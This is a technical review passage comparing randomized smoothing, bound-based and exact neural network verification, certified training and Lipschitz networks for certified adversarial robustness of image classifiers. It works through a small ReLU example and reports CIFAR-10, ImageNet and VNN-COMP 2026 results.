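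The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method that uses the largest noise level that can certify each input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
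| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Selected σ, before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Selected σ, after fine-tuning | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The reported gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 are relative, and each amounts to about six percentage points. As on ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the fine-tuned method at the smaller radii (here, up to 1.25), even though the fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned.

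Before fine-tuning, the selected noise level did worse than a fixed σ = 1 at radii of 1.25 and above. Much of the improvement at large radii therefore depends on fine-tuning the main classifier, and the comparison doesn't show how a fixed σ = 1 would perform with similar fine-tuning.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing, so the second certificate adds about 60% to the time. Multiscale took 20.21 seconds on average, but up to 42.21 for images that needed three rounds. Ordinary predictions also need two votes, one to select σ and one to select the label.

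The estimator can also choose between networks trained for different noise levels. In a test with two such networks on CIFAR-10, using stronger networks improved the combined system without any change to the method. Sun and colleagues suggest that a smoothed estimator could similarly send inputs to networks with deterministic certificates, which require no sampling, but they leave this to future work.

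## Methods that analyse the network itself

A smoothing certificate uses only a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. A program with access to the network's weights can instead bound the network's output over the whole neighbourhood of the input, without adding noise. The main tools are layer-by-layer bounds, exact search and Lipschitz constants. A network small enough to check by hand shows how they differ.

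The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. The score is s = 2.5 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units, and the network returns label A when s is positive. At the clean input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the score is 2.5. In this example, the adversary may change each input by up to 1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 1).

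### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works through the network one layer at a time and calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value.

| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | −1 | 3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 3 |
| s | −0.5 | 5.5 |

The lower bound on s is negative, so the prediction gets no certificate. But the true minimum of s is 0.5, at (1, −1), so no permitted change alters the label.

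Every interval is exact except the one in the last row, which is too wide. Its limit of −0.5 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 3, but h₂ equals 3 only at (2, −1), where h₁ is 1. The intervals do not reflect that both units depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network this error can build up from layer to layer.

### Sloping bounds and exact search

Tighter methods keep track of that dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the ReLU is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives

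s ≥ 2.5 + α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum is at a corner of the permitted square. The minimum is −0.5 for α = 0, zero for α = 1 and 0.25 for α = 0.75, so a slope of 0.75 certifies the prediction. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

The bound of 0.25 is still below the true minimum because the upper line for h₂ lies above the ReLU. Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases according to the sign of a ReLU's input. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 2.5. Otherwise h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and α = 1 gives a minimum of exactly 0.5. One split is enough here, but a network with k ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign can require 2^k cases.

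Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a binary variable a for each unit. The constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give the sloping upper line again.

Satisfiability solvers treat the choices as logical variables. NeuralSAT, for example, combines bounds on the network with clause learning. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the program records a rule that excludes that set from the rest of the search.

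With enough time, these searches either prove the property or find a counterexample. But the problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), so every known method can take exponential time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes a set of test problems from the annual competition that shows why. Each problem turns a logical formula into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such formula.

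### Training a network to be easy to verify

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by adjusting their weights to reduce the worst loss that the bounds allow. Interval bounds currently give the best training results, even though they are loose. The leading methods combine them with attacks. SABR propagates a smaller box around an adversarial input, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss under attack.

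This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the resulting network may suit only one kind of verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that a linear-programming certificate covered 88% of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for a network trained to suit it, but 42% for a network trained for a different relaxation.

Ladner and colleagues' report gives the following CIFAR-10 figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP and checked with α,β-CROWN.

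| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy without an adversary | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 7 layers, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 7 layers | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 7 layers, wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network might be more robust than the standard one, but the verifier timed out before determining which was more robust. If all the wider network's undecided images were safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, while the standard network's could be at most 72.6%.

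Networks of this kind are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a seven-layer network, to match recent work. Ladner and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 28.4% at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

Kaulen and colleagues doubt that certified training has improved as much as published results suggest. Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one hand-picked setting of each method. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range of this trade-off, many older methods did better than their published figures, and the gains of recent years shrank, especially at larger radii.

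### The 2026 verification competition

α,β-CROWN came first in the competition's regular track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. NeuralSAT came fourth with 2,637.

Splitting accounts for much of this performance. On 200 CIFAR-100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and found counterexamples for 33. SuperSimple, a baseline that combines an attack with sloping bounds but never splits, also found 33 counterexamples but proved none of the problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had already removed those that the simplest sloping bounds could prove, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

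In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. The allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, so the result is not a certified accuracy at any one radius. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems drawn from certified-training networks, many of them problems chosen for difficulty.

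### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

If a network's score can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, a prediction with score s cannot change within distance s/K. K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers always gives a valid bound.

In the example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2, the ReLUs never increase a distance, and the output weights (1, −1) have length √2. The product is K = 2, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.25. The nearest point where the score reaches zero is (1.25, −1.25), at a distance of 1.275, so the certificate is nearly exact.

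The product can also be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together the layers change nothing, but the product of their constants is 100. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the training overhead of these layers as limited, while Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider it a major obstacle to building large networks.

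Most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues reached two billion with two changes:

- Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every training step. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small, nearly exact rotation and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.
- LipNeXt mixes information between pixels by shifting part of the data sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

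Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network certifies 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. It has 512 million parameters, and its training data included synthetic images from a diffusion model. Without extra data, enlarging a network from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attribute to overfitting. On ImageNet, they certify 41.2% of images at 36/255 and, with a separately trained network, 22.4% at radius 1.

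### What each guarantee requires and covers

All these certificates apply to the network itself, whereas the ratio argument covers only its smoothed version. In the small example, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 around (1, 0), the network returns A with probability 0.9973, which gives a certified radius of 1.39. This radius holds for the smoothed classifier but not for the network, whose label changes at a distance of 1.275. The smoothed classifier's label changes further away because smoothing averages over the corner of the decision boundary.

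| | Bounds and exact search | Lipschitz network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | All weights, and a bound for every operation | All weights, and a constant for every layer | Answers on noisy copies |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Holds with high probability, typically 99.9% per input |
| Classifier covered | The network | The network | The smoothed classifier |
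| Training | Certified training, for most useful results | Constrained layers | Any, but the network must cope with noise |
| Cost of a certificate | From about two runs (intervals) to over 1,000 seconds | One run | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Cost of a prediction | One run | One run | About 100 runs or more |
| Size reached | 138 million parameters, on selected problems | 2 billion parameters | No limit from the proof |

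Lipschitz networks need the least computation for a useful certificate because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the same run produces both the label and the radius. Smoothing has the weakest requirements, so Chen and colleagues could certify a detector built on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition, by contrast, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard operation to make verification easier.

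Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes significantly more noisy copies. However, when every copy receives the same label, cutting the permitted error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed to certify a given radius.

Deterministic proofs also depend on correct software. The competition counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from the verifier nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. The count includes missing counterexamples, so not all were false proofs. Like the smoothing proofs, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

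### Whether smoothing is still ahead

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing, under ℓ2 distance, with a method by Wong and colleagues that trains a network alongside a relaxation-based certificate. When both methods used the same small residual network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer base classifier, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attributed the result to the other method's training, which regularised its networks so heavily that many of their weights became zero.

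The table compares the deterministic figures above with smoothing results from Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Some entries are ranges because the experiments used different radii. An image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one, so the result at the next larger radius gives a lower limit and the result at the next smaller radius gives an upper limit. For ℓ∞, the smoothing figures use the ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ neighbourhood.

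| Images | Distance and radius | Best deterministic figure | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | at least 64.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 57.0% to 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 68.6% | 57.0% to 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 55.8% | at least 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.0% | at least 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.5% | 8.8% to 19.5% |

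On ImageNet, smoothing is still well ahead. Even Cohen and colleagues' 2019 result of 37% at radius 1 exceeds the 22.4% that a two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network reached in 2026. On CIFAR-10, smoothing leads by at least one percentage point at radius 108/255, but the limits are too wide to show which approach is ahead at the two smaller ℓ2 radii. Unlike the 2019 test, these comparisons involve different networks and training data, so they rank complete systems rather than proof methods.

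For ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, the order reverses at 8/255, where certified training scores at least 16 points higher than any smoothing method Sun and colleagues tested. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still calls converted Gaussian certificates state of the art for ℓ∞ robustness, citing 2020 work by Yang and colleagues. At this radius, that description can be true only among smoothing methods.
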